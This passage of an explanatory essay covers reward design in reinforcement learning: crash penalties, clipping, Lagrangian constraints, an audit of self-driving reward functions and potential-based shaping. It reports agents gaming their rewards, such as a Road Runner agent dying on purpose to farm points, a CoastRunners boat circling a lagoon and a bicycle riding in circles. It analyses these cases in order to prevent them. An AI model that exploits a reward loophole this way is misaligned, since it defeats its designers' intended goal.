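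A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because no penalty affects training while the agent never incurs it. Replaying stored experience only delays the problem. Suppose an agent causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps and stores its last million steps, the number that Saunders and colleagues stored for Space Invaders. The store then holds about ten catastrophes, and a training batch of 32 steps includes one about once in 3,000 updates. After a million steps without a catastrophe, the store holds none.

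Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a hill, moves left or right at each turn, and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The right policy is to go left above a certain height and right below it. A DQN agent quickly learns to avoid the edge, but with further training it ends up always moving right. A fall carries no penalty of its own and only ends the rewards, so this result shows that the agent forgets, but it doesn't test a large penalty directly, which the Pong experiment does.

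### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is to store dangerous states permanently. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. A second network, the fear model F, trains on batches drawn half from each buffer and learns to predict the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. The agent then learns from DQN's usual target minus λ · F(s′), where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. The danger buffer keeps its examples however long the agent goes without a catastrophe, so the fear model continues to train on them. The penalty also applies as the agent approaches danger, while it can still turn back.

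In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 steps and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. The method also did far better than plain DQN in Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, but only with a suitable radius. With a radius of 5, some agents kept failing because the fear model detected danger only when it was too late to keep the pole from falling, so the researchers raised the radius to 20. Training DQN more often on its stored catastrophes, without a fear model, didn't help.

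The results were less uniform in three Atari games, where Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe:

- In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more and died less often.
- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, plain DQN never scored within the time allowed, and the agent with intrinsic fear improved quickly.
- In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more but died about as often as plain DQN.

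The researchers suspect that the Seaquest agent had a strong incentive to trade lives for points. This is plausible because, with a fear factor of 0.5 and a radius of 5 steps, the penalties leading up to one death total about 3 at most. The fear model can keep an agent from forgetting a danger, but the agent will still accept the danger if the reward is greater than the penalty.

Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the fear penalty can reduce the agent's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, then training with an accurate fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most λε, where λ is the fear factor. With a fear factor of 40 and an ε of 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.04. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will be safe. The method also needs real catastrophes to learn from, so it can prevent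 repeats but not the first one.

### When an early death pays

A penalty can also fail because the agent gains something by dying. Saunders and colleagues describe such a case in Road Runner, a game in which the player collects birdseed while fleeing a coyote. An agent can learn to get itself killed at a precise moment so that it repeats part of level 1, where it earns more points than it could on level 2. They call this the Score Exploit and credit it to earlier work by Bellemare and colleagues. One of Saunders and colleagues' agents found a variant in which it waited in the top right corner for the coyote.

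This is a learnable loophole in the game's score, which does not fall when the agent loses a life. It works only because play continues after the death, so an agent that treats each lost life as the end of the episode would gain nothing from it. The Road Runner agents with the large penalty also died in bad runs, but because they got stuck at random times with a policy that killed them quickly and brought them large negative rewards. Their deaths were a failure of learning, since they were doing badly on the reward they were trained on.

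A penalty for each step can make dying early the better choice even when death ends the episode. Designers often subtract a small amount at every step so that the agent finishes sooner. Suppose this step penalty is 0.1 and clipping has reduced the crash penalty from 1000 to 1. Ten steps then lose as much reward as a crash, so the agent scores higher by crashing at once than by going through a longer stretch without reward. Without clipping, crashing at once would score higher only for stretches longer than 10,000 steps. If the stretch ends in a goal worth 1, the threshold with clipping rises from 10 steps to 20, because 1 − 0.1n equals −1 at n = 20.

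Discounting limits the problem, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the penalties for even an endless stretch of such steps add up to only 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Any crash penalty above 10 therefore removes the incentive to crash, but a clipped penalty can't be that large. The incentive is probably strongest early in training, when an agent hasn't yet found the goal and every route seems to bring only penalties. An agent that learns to crash at that stage may never find the goal.

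In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) observed the effect in trained agents. In their Lava Gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.1 per step and sometimes slips in a random direction. They varied the penalty for entering the lava from 0 to 5. Agents with small penalties learned unsafe policies that ended the episode early.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

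The same researchers worked out how large a penalty has to be in tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. Let ordinary rewards lie between R_MIN and R_MAX. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the best policy makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as the environment allows if the reward for that ending is lower than both R_MIN and

(R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C.

D is the greatest expected length of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, take the largest difference between their chances of a safe ending from the same starting state. C is the smallest of these values across all pairs.

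A less safe policy can gain at most R_MAX − R_MIN on each of D steps, and somewhere it raises the risk of catastrophe by at least C. A penalty is large enough if the penalty times C exceeds the total possible gain. For rewards between −1 and 1, episodes of 1,000 steps and a C of 0.01, this threshold is 2 × 1,000/0.01 = 200,000. No clipped penalty can satisfy the condition if ordinary rewards use the whole clipping range, because the penalty has to be worse than the worst ordinary reward.

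Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim the converse, that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but their own example contradicts this. The agent starts one step from an unsafe ending and two steps from the goal, which it reaches through a middle state. Each ordinary move costs 1. If every move succeeds, the trip to the goal costs 2, so the unsafe ending has to cost more than 2, as the formula gives. Now suppose that each move fails with probability 0.25. A failed first move takes the agent to the other destination, and a failed move from the middle leaves it where it is. Whichever way the agent heads first, it may land in the middle or at the unsafe ending, but heading for the goal makes the middle more likely. It therefore prefers to head for the goal as soon as the unsafe ending costs more than the route through the middle, which costs 1 + 1/0.75 ≈ 2.33 on average. The formula,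 with D = 2 and C = 0.5, gives 4. Its penalty is always large enough, but a smaller one may be enough for a particular task.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- Unsafe states end the episode, which they don't in the Pong experiment.
- The agent doesn't discount future rewards.
- A policy that never finishes has an unboundedly bad return, which rules out a delivery robot that can wait in its depot for free.
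- All unsafe endings are equally bad.

It also describes the best policy, and an agent that forgets may never settle on that policy.

Designers rarely know D or C, so the researchers let the agent set its own penalty, using the gap between the lowest and highest values its network has estimated so far. In Lava Gridworld, these penalties stayed below 3 and grew when the agent slipped more often.

Setting the penalty far too high is safe according to the theorem but causes problems in practice. In Lava Gridworld, agents with larger penalties took longer to learn. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes another method for safe reinforcement learning, warns that large penalty coefficients can make gradients noisier and agents overcautious. A penalty of 200,000 would also far outweigh the small rewards that teach an agent its task.

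### Limits on the rate of catastrophes

Instead of choosing a penalty, a designer can choose how many catastrophes to tolerate and let the training algorithm find the penalty. The agent then maximises its expected return subject to

c ≤ d,

where c is the expected number of catastrophes per episode and d is the limit. Lagrangian methods, a common way to solve such problems, subtract λ from the reward for each catastrophe and keep adjusting λ by the rule

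λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − d)),

where η is a small step size. The penalty grows while catastrophes exceed the limit and shrinks when they fall below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation".

This arrangement can work alongside clipping because the algorithm counts catastrophes separately from the score. If the agent kept shooting its barriers in Space Invaders, the algorithm could clip the points to 1 and still raise the penalty λ to 5, as long as it subtracted λ after clipping.

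Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for a fast route with a 5% crash risk and 8 for a slow route with a 0.1% risk, whether or not it crashes. With a crash penalty below about 41, the robot always takes the fast route, and above that it always takes the slow one. If the company tolerates crashes on 1% of trips, the best policy takes the fast route on about 18% of them. No fixed penalty makes the robot prefer this policy to all others, because at the break-even penalty it is indifferent between all mixtures of the two routes.

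Experiments show similar jumps. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested five fixed penalties on a simulated drone that learned from recorded data. Under the strictest of three limits, the drone's safety costs were 18.2, 16.5, 2.5, 0 and 0 times the limit. The last two penalties kept the drone safe but pushed its cost further below the limit than required, and the paper notes that overly large penalties sacrifice reward. The paper's own method, which adapts the penalty during training, produced a cost of 0.23 times the limit.

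Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. In one test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, 15 did. They concede that a finer search might find a coefficient that works, and the test involved no reinforcement learning. They also argue that in some problems no coefficient can produce the required solution. This is less of a problem for reinforcement learning agents that can mix policies, as the robot does, but a fixed penalty still gives them no reason to choose the right mixture.

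Their argument about accountability also applies to clipping. Others can check a stated limit and see when someone decides to relax it. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Clipping a crash penalty from 1000 to 1 is an extreme case, because the designer may not realise the requirement has changed. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, where no clear threshold exists.

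Constraints have their own difficulties. If λ reacts too slowly, the agent breaks the limit, and if it reacts too strongly, the agent becomes overcautious. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that Lagrangian methods don't guarantee that the agent respects the limit before training has converged. Constrained Policy Optimization, an alternative, keeps each update close to the limit in theory. Several works from 2026 try to steady the multiplier:

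- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a technique from control engineering and report up to 74% fewer violations.
- *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the mathematically best multiplier jumps from one extreme to the other as costs cross the limit, and replaces the jump with a smooth response.
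- *LOCU* (2026) tested an existing controller on a task with several limits at once and found it reasonably stable only within a narrow range of settings.

Safety may also require giving up a lot of reward, however the algorithm sets the penalty. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried fixed penalty multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for values that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level. In CarGoal, a simulated driving task, even a multiplier of 0.3 reduced the return below that threshold.

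Nangue Tasse and colleagues provide the main evidence in favour of penalties. They trained a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards, where any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Agents trained with Constrained Policy Optimization or a Lagrangian method, both with a limit of zero collisions, still crashed often. Replacing the −1 with a penalty that the agent estimated itself greatly reduced crashes but also lowered returns. When collisions no longer ended the episode, their agent still had fewer collisions than the others but struggled to earn reward. The comparison favours their method in the setting it was designed for and used 2019 implementations of the rival methods, so it is weak evidence against constraints in general.

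In a Lagrangian method with a limit of zero catastrophes, λ never falls. An agent that explores at random will cause occasional catastrophes, so λ can grow until the agent is too cautious to learn. With a limit above zero, the agent has no incentive to cause fewer catastrophes than the limit allows. Neither setting prevents the agent from forgetting a danger, because λ can't rise in response until the agent has returned to that danger.

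## Crash penalties in published reward functions for self-driving cars

Car crashes can kill people, so anyone who trains a self-driving car by reinforcement learning has to decide how much reward to subtract for a crash. Knox and colleagues audited how researchers had made that decision, in a paper released as a preprint in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. The audit covered every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus six from more specialised venues, for a total of 19. They studied ten of these closely. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode, so they obtained the other nine specifications by writing to the authors.

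### The eight checks

Each check looks for one kind of problem:

1. Unsafe reward shaping: the reward pays for behaviour that the designer associates with good driving, with no assurance that the best policy stays the same.
2. Preference orderings: the worse of two drives has the higher return.
3. Indifference points: the reward function tolerates more risk than people would.
4. Learnable loopholes: the reward function encourages a bad habit that trained policies show.
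5. Missing attributes: an outcome that matters, such as the passengers' comfort, has no effect on the reward.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms count the same outcome, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well.
8. Incomplete description: the paper leaves out part of the problem it set the agent.

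In the journal version, a reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failures on the last three are only warnings. Knox and colleagues judged that each of the ten reward functions lacked at least one attribute, though they call this exercise highly subjective.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping. Some rewarded overtaking, for example, and one penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, including eight of these thirteen, and none of the eight separated its shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that the shaping was safe.

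### A crash halfway and a parked car

To check preference orderings, a designer picks two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way and computes their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with staying parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions (collisions appear to be impossible in the tenth's task). In seven of the nine, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return.

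| Task | Penalty for a crash | Return: crash halfway | Return: parked | Return: safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original reward of the CARLA simulator | 0.00002, plus 2 for leaving the lane | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, with imitation of human drivers | 50 or 100, plus 100 per step in the wrong lane | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with traffic lights | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
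| Town driving, with a separate motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 10, plus 1 for leaving the lane | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians (LeTS-Drive) | 500, plus 1,000 times the squared speed | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

These returns depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, and they leave out discounting. But all seven crash returns are well above zero, so the crash would still have the higher return even if staying parked always returned 0. Knox and colleagues don't hold the racing game to real-world safety standards, which leaves six failures among eight. They didn't calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but from reading those reward functions they expect a similar proportion of failures.

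The penalties fail because the agent collects the other rewards at every step. At its best speed on the roundabout, the car earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so it needs less than a quarter of a second to recover the 11 points it loses for leaving the lane and crashing. On the highway, it recovers the crash penalty in a third of a second. In the town task with imitation, it needs less than two seconds to recover the 1,100 points it loses for a crash and a second spent in the wrong lane. In the task with traffic lights, the reward always lies between −1 and 1, as it would after clipping, and the crash penalty is no larger than the reward the car can earn in one well-driven step.

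These functions still discourage crashing, since a safe arrival yields two to three times as much total reward as a crash halfway. But most of that difference is the reward for the second half of the route. Under the original CARLA reward, a crash in the last metre reduces the total reward by only about 2 points out of 1,003.

An operator would normally decide whether a parked car sets out, but the car itself makes similar choices on the road whenever it can either go now or wait for a safer moment. With five metres left on the roundabout route, the remaining reward is about 49. Waiting for one second reduces the reward by 1, while an immediate crash subtracts 11 and forfeits the remaining 49. The agent therefore gains by going if the risk of a crash is below 1/60, or about 1.7%, which is a high risk to take to save one second.

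*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general measure of how closely a person's preferences over distributions of trajectories match those that a reward function implies. A distribution can include a small chance of a crash, so the measure can cover attitudes to risk. It is only as reliable as the preferences people state, and few people have a clear view of how much worse a crash every 10,000 km is than one every 20,000 km.

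### Kilometres per collision

The intersection and LeTS-Drive rewards passed the preference check, since a crash in either has a lower return than staying parked. To find out how much risk they tolerate, Knox and colleagues computed their indifference points, expressed as the probability of success p that solves

G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1−p)·G(crash).

They then convert p into a distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1−p) successful trips for each crash. A successful trip covers the full route length L, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway covers half of it, so

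km per collision = (p/(1−p) + 0.5) · L.

For a 10 km route where arriving returns 100, crashing −1000 and staying parked 0, the break-even probability of arrival, p, is 1000/1100, or about 0.909. At that rate, the agent completes ten trips for each crash. Counting 5 km for the trip that ends in the crash, it drives 10 × 10 + 5 = 105 km per collision. An agent that maximises this return will therefore drive if it crashes less often than once every 105 km. If clipping reduced the returns for arriving and crashing to 1 and −1, this threshold would fall to 15 km.

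LeTS-Drive was the strictest of the nine. Its indifference point is 0.9617, which means that it tolerates a crash on 3.8% of trips. Each trip is only about 40 metres long, so this comes to 1.02 km per collision. For the intersection, p is 0.8349 and the distance is about 0.11 km. (The preprint gives the LeTS-Drive crash return as −515.71, which is the value for a collision at zero speed. The stated indifference point fits a return of about −2,342, the figure in the table above.)

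The LeTS-Drive figure also depends on the time limit, because a parked car loses 0.1 points at each step until the episode ends at 120 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds, a parked car would lose half as many points, and the result would be about 3.2 km per collision. If the car could decline the trip without a penalty, it would never drive, because even a safe arrival has a return of −31.

### The drunk teenager

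Knox and colleagues compared these distances with the crash rates of American drivers. Their data come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which combines police-reported crashes from 2014 and 2015 with a survey of how far people drive. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 112,000 km. To estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age, Knox and colleagues multiplied that rate by 37, which gives about one crash every 3,000 km.

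None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. Knox and colleagues say that LeTS-Drive's would accept a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often, though the published crash rate gives a factor closer to 3,000. For the intersection reward function, the factor is about 27,000. They used sober and drunk teenagers for comparison because American law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, so the risk that society accepts probably lies between those of the two groups.

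The benchmark is very rough. The factor of 37 comes from work by Peck and colleagues on drivers with at least 0.08% alcohol in their blood. A related analysis, *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* (2008), found that alcohol raises crash risk more for drivers under 21 than for older ones. Its data came from *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving*, a roadside study in two cities that covered 2,871 crashes and compared each driver with two others who passed the same place a week later. The sample probably included few drunk drivers aged 16 or 17, so any multiplier for that group is uncertain. The ordinary teenage crash rate also includes some drivers who had been drinking.

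Several other differences make the human drivers look safer than they would in a fair comparison. Police reports miss many minor bumps that a simulator would record as collisions. The human figures average over all kinds of road, whereas the two driving tasks consist only of intersections, curves and crowds, where there are presumably more crashes per kilometre. These differences could easily change the result by a factor of ten, but probably not by a factor of 3,000.

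(Knox and colleagues also name drivers in their fifties as the safest. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, drivers in their sixties crash least, about once every 670,000 km.)

The formula can also give the penalty needed to meet a given standard of safety. On the 10 km route with 100 points for arriving, the reward for a crash would have to be about −30,000 to match the drunk teenager and about −1.1 million to match the sober one. Penalties this large would cause severe training difficulties of the kind that led Atari researchers to clip rewards.

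Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money so that designers can set the penalty less arbitrarily. American agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and in 2020 the Department of Transportation valued one statistical life at $11.6 million. Among drivers in their thirties, about 0.37% of police-reported crashes are fatal. At one death per fatal crash, the average crash costs about $42,000 in lives alone. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to the people involved, the reward function would require about 21,000 km per collision, which is between the figures for the two teenagers. Counting injuries and damage would raise the required distance.

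### Testing a trajectory for a loophole

Indifference points show how a reward function treats risk, but not whether it encourages bad habits in ordinary driving. The loophole test can reveal such habits. It is a preference check that compares a trained agent's observed trajectory with a minimally edited version.

Knox and colleagues found one example, in the racing game. Its designers reported that their cars did not take the best line around the track, partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center". One of their reward functions was

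r = v(cos α − d),

where v is the speed along the track, α is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre. On a bend with a 100-metre centre line, the observed car stays in the middle. The edited car cuts the corner, as a racing driver would, and is half a metre from the centre on average. Speed summed over equal time steps is just distance, so without discounting both cars get the same credit for progress, however fast they go. If d is in metres, the edited car then loses about half of that credit for leaving the centre, so the worse line has about twice the return. The designers also tried a version that penalised only distances beyond half the road's width. Under that reward the two lines score the same, and the loophole disappears.

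The test can mislead when the bad behaviour is risky. If a car overtakes on a blind bend without crashing and arrives a minute sooner, that trajectory will outscore one in which the car waits, provided the reward function penalises travel time. This is true even if the crash penalty is large enough to make such overtaking worse than waiting on average. For risky behaviour, a designer needs to compare expected returns over many drives.

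Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suggest that the designers would have noticed an agent exploiting such a loophole during development and changed the reward to prevent it.

### Penalties that keep the car parked

Some designers might defend low crash penalties by arguing that a realistic penalty would teach the car not to move. On the 10 km route, a car that is still learning and crashes on half its trips has an expected return of 50 − 500 = −450. It can do better by staying parked, but then it never learns to drive.

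Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but say that a good starting policy or properly designed shaping may prevent it. They add that no fixed penalty suits the whole of training, because the largest penalty under which a car will still drive depends on how well it drives. They therefore propose that the designer set the true crash penalty at a level acceptable on real roads, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the car improves. Because training ends with the true reward function, the schedule doesn't change which policy is best.

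If an arrival earns 100 points, a car that crashes on a fraction q of its trips gains on average by driving as long as the crash penalty is below 100(1−q)/q. That limit is 100 for a car that crashes on half its trips, 900 at 10% and 9,900 at 1%. With the drunk teenager's penalty of about 30,000, the car gains only if it crashes on fewer than about 0.33% of trips. If it never becomes that safe, it will stop driving when the penalty rises, which is the right outcome for a car that crashes so often.

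This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it, and they leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from a reward function that passes the first three checks. The schedule could also lead to the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong, because by the time the penalty reaches its full value, the car rarely crashes and few training examples include the penalty.

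### Reward design by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They chose a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the behaviour. This process could easily produce low crash penalties. If a large penalty leaves the car parked and a smaller one gets it moving, the designer keeps the smaller one, even though lowering the penalty also raises the expected return of risky driving. Knox and colleagues think trial and error is appropriate for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when designers learn from an agent's behaviour that they had misunderstood their own goal.

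*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied the effects of designing reward functions by trial and error. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. The experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

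The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. With one reward function, agents stayed fed for a total of 5,000 to 20,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, but for 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. A smaller comparison of four algorithms on 107 reward functions gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Because the totals cover all of training, some of this variation reflects how quickly the agents learned, and the final policies may have differed less.

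They then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to design a reward function for the same task. Every available algorithm could learn from a simple reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the participants added shaping. For 53% of them, the best policy under their final reward function failed at the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangements, 15 had overfitted, meaning that an earlier function did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is lenient because one algorithm is enough, so the 53% figure is more worrying.

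The interviews suggest a cause. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was on its own, while only 30% considered how rewards add up over time. One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The ranking is sensible, but the agent earns the most by standing at the water and drinking forever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step. To get food, it would have to cross the grid and risk the −1 on the way.

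The driving rewards may have the same origin. A crash penalty of 100 looks large next to the 60 points that a car earns per step at 60 km/h, and a designer would have to add up the rewards for the whole drive to see how little it matters. Booth and colleagues tested only one small task, though, and nobody has repeated the experiment with driving.

### Driving rewards from 2025

Many of the same terms remain in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most common. It also describes a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car collects this bonus too, so adding it increases the reward for staying parked and may not make the car drive more safely.

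A reward function in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fails the preference check. The car gets 1 point for each metre it travels along a highway, minus a penalty for steering. It loses 100 points if it collides or is nearly stationary after the first ten seconds, and either event ends the episode. A parked car therefore scores −100, while one that crashes after x metres scores x − 100, minus the steering penalty. So crashing scores higher than staying parked whenever the reward for progress exceeds the steering penalty.

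The penalty for standing still causes much of the problem. Without it, a car would have to drive 100 metres before crashing, or five seconds at 20 metres per second, to end up better off than if it had stayed parked. The penalty also leaves a possible loophole. It applies only below 0.02 metres per second, so a car that creeps along at 0.03 metres per second avoids it and earns a tiny positive reward. Creeping therefore earns more than standing still, but an agent that can drive well would earn far more by doing so. The reward's treatment of risk may matter little for the paper's purpose, which is to compare how well agents cope with unfamiliar weather.

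*CaRL* (2025) drops most of the shaping. Its reward is based mainly on route completion, and an infraction either ends the episode or scales the reward down. This comes much closer to passing the first check, because the reward measures an outcome and doesn't prescribe a way of driving. The paper also reports that PPO failed to optimise a popular shaped reward when given more samples per update, but continued to work well with the simpler reward. This result is consistent with designers having fitted the shaped reward to a particular training setup, but doesn't prove that they did.

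The simpler reward can still favor a risky trip over staying parked. A parked car completes none of its route and earns nothing, while a car that crashes halfway earns reward for the half it completed. Ending the episode doesn't take that reward back, and multiplying it by a positive factor leaves it above zero. Unless the designers also subtract something for a crash, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked. CaRL nevertheless outperformed other reinforcement learning methods with more complex rewards by a wide margin on a CARLA benchmark. Such a benchmark compares ways of completing a route, so a car gets no credit for refusing a trip that is too dangerous.

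## Agents that circle for progress rewards: a boat race, a bicycle and a clipped shaping reward

A car that earns reward for completing its route can collect the reward for each stretch of road only once. Many progress rewards lack this limit. If an agent can earn reward repeatedly for the same progress, going in circles may bring a higher return than finishing the task.

### Targets in a lagoon

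CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people would assume the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives no points for progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its laps to arrive just as the targets reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average.

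OpenAI had included the game in an internal racing benchmark because its researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The assumption is probably sound for human players, since someone who wants to win hits the targets on the way. The designers would therefore have had little warning from human scores that a player could score well without finishing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why looping can score more than racing. Suppose the course has 50 targets worth 100 points each and takes 100 seconds to complete. An agent that races earns 5,000 points, or 50 per second. If the three targets in the lagoon reappear every five seconds, an agent that circles there earns 300 points per lap, or 60 per second, and collects 6,000 points in the same 100 seconds. It can also keep scoring after that, whereas finishing the race ends the scoring. With a time limit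 of 300 seconds, the loop earns 18,000 points. Even a loop that earned only 40 points per second would pass the race's total after 125 seconds.

The designers could make finishing the better choice by adding a bonus for it. With these numbers, the bonus would have to exceed 1,000 points under a 100-second time limit and 13,000 under a 300-second limit. Clipping each reward at 1 would reduce any such bonus to 1. Finishing would then return 51 (50 from the targets and 1 from the bonus), less than the 60 from 100 seconds in the lagoon.

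OpenAI reports that the loop scored more than an agent could get by completing the course normally, so better training would not have sent the boat to the finish. The behaviour also meets Knox and colleagues' loophole test, since replacing the laps with an ordinary race lowers the score. OpenAI did not publish raw scores or the number of training runs, so the 20% is weak evidence of how reliably an agent would find the lagoon.

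OpenAI suggested three remedies. The agent could learn from demonstrations, since nearly all human players would try to finish. People could rate its episodes, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. The agent could also infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, where finishing usually matters. OpenAI warned that this last approach could go wrong, because an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road hardly matters when the stakes are higher.

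### A bicycle that earned reward for approaching

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Learning both at once is hard, so they used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology. They eventually succeeded, but with one of their reward functions the agent gained reward for riding towards the goal and lost none for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

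To see what the circles were worth, suppose the agent gets 1 for each metre by which it reduces its distance to the goal. If d is the distance before a step and d′ the distance after it, the signed progress is d − d′, which is negative when the bicycle moves away. Leaving the negative values out gives

r = max(0, d − d′).

This has the same effect as clipping a signed progress reward at zero from below, which keeps gains and removes losses, although the designers didn't describe it as clipping.

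If the bicycle rides in a circle of radius R that doesn't contain the goal, it gets 2R closer to the goal during one half of each lap and 2R farther away during the other. The signed progress adds up to 0, but the clipped progress adds up to 2R. At the radii that Randløv and Alstrøm observed, each lap would earn as much reward as 40 to 100 metres of real progress.

If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns 60 per lap, so the agent passes 1,000 on its 17th lap, after about 3.2 kilometres. Each lap is 188 metres long, so circling earns 0.32 per metre, compared with 1 for the straight route. Circling earns more in total only because the agent can keep doing it indefinitely, while the straight ride ends at the goal.

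Discounting can therefore reverse the comparison. If γ is the discount for each metre ridden, the straight ride is worth (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − γ) and endless circling is worth roughly 0.32/(1 − γ). Circling is worth more only if a reward 1,000 metres away keeps more than about 68% of its value. An agent that discounts more steeply than this should prefer to ride straight, but it might still learn to circle, because a bicycle is stable in a circle of the right size and an agent that can't yet steer straight receives reward for every lap. The reward function does reward circling, but the report of circles doesn't show that circling was the best policy available.

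### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe to add. They start from any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's discount factor. They prove that adding F never changes which policies are optimal. The proof works for any Φ, including a badly chosen one.

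For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, F is then d − d′, the signed progress. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The shaping rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the agent returns to where it started, sₙ is s₀ and the total is zero, whatever route it took.

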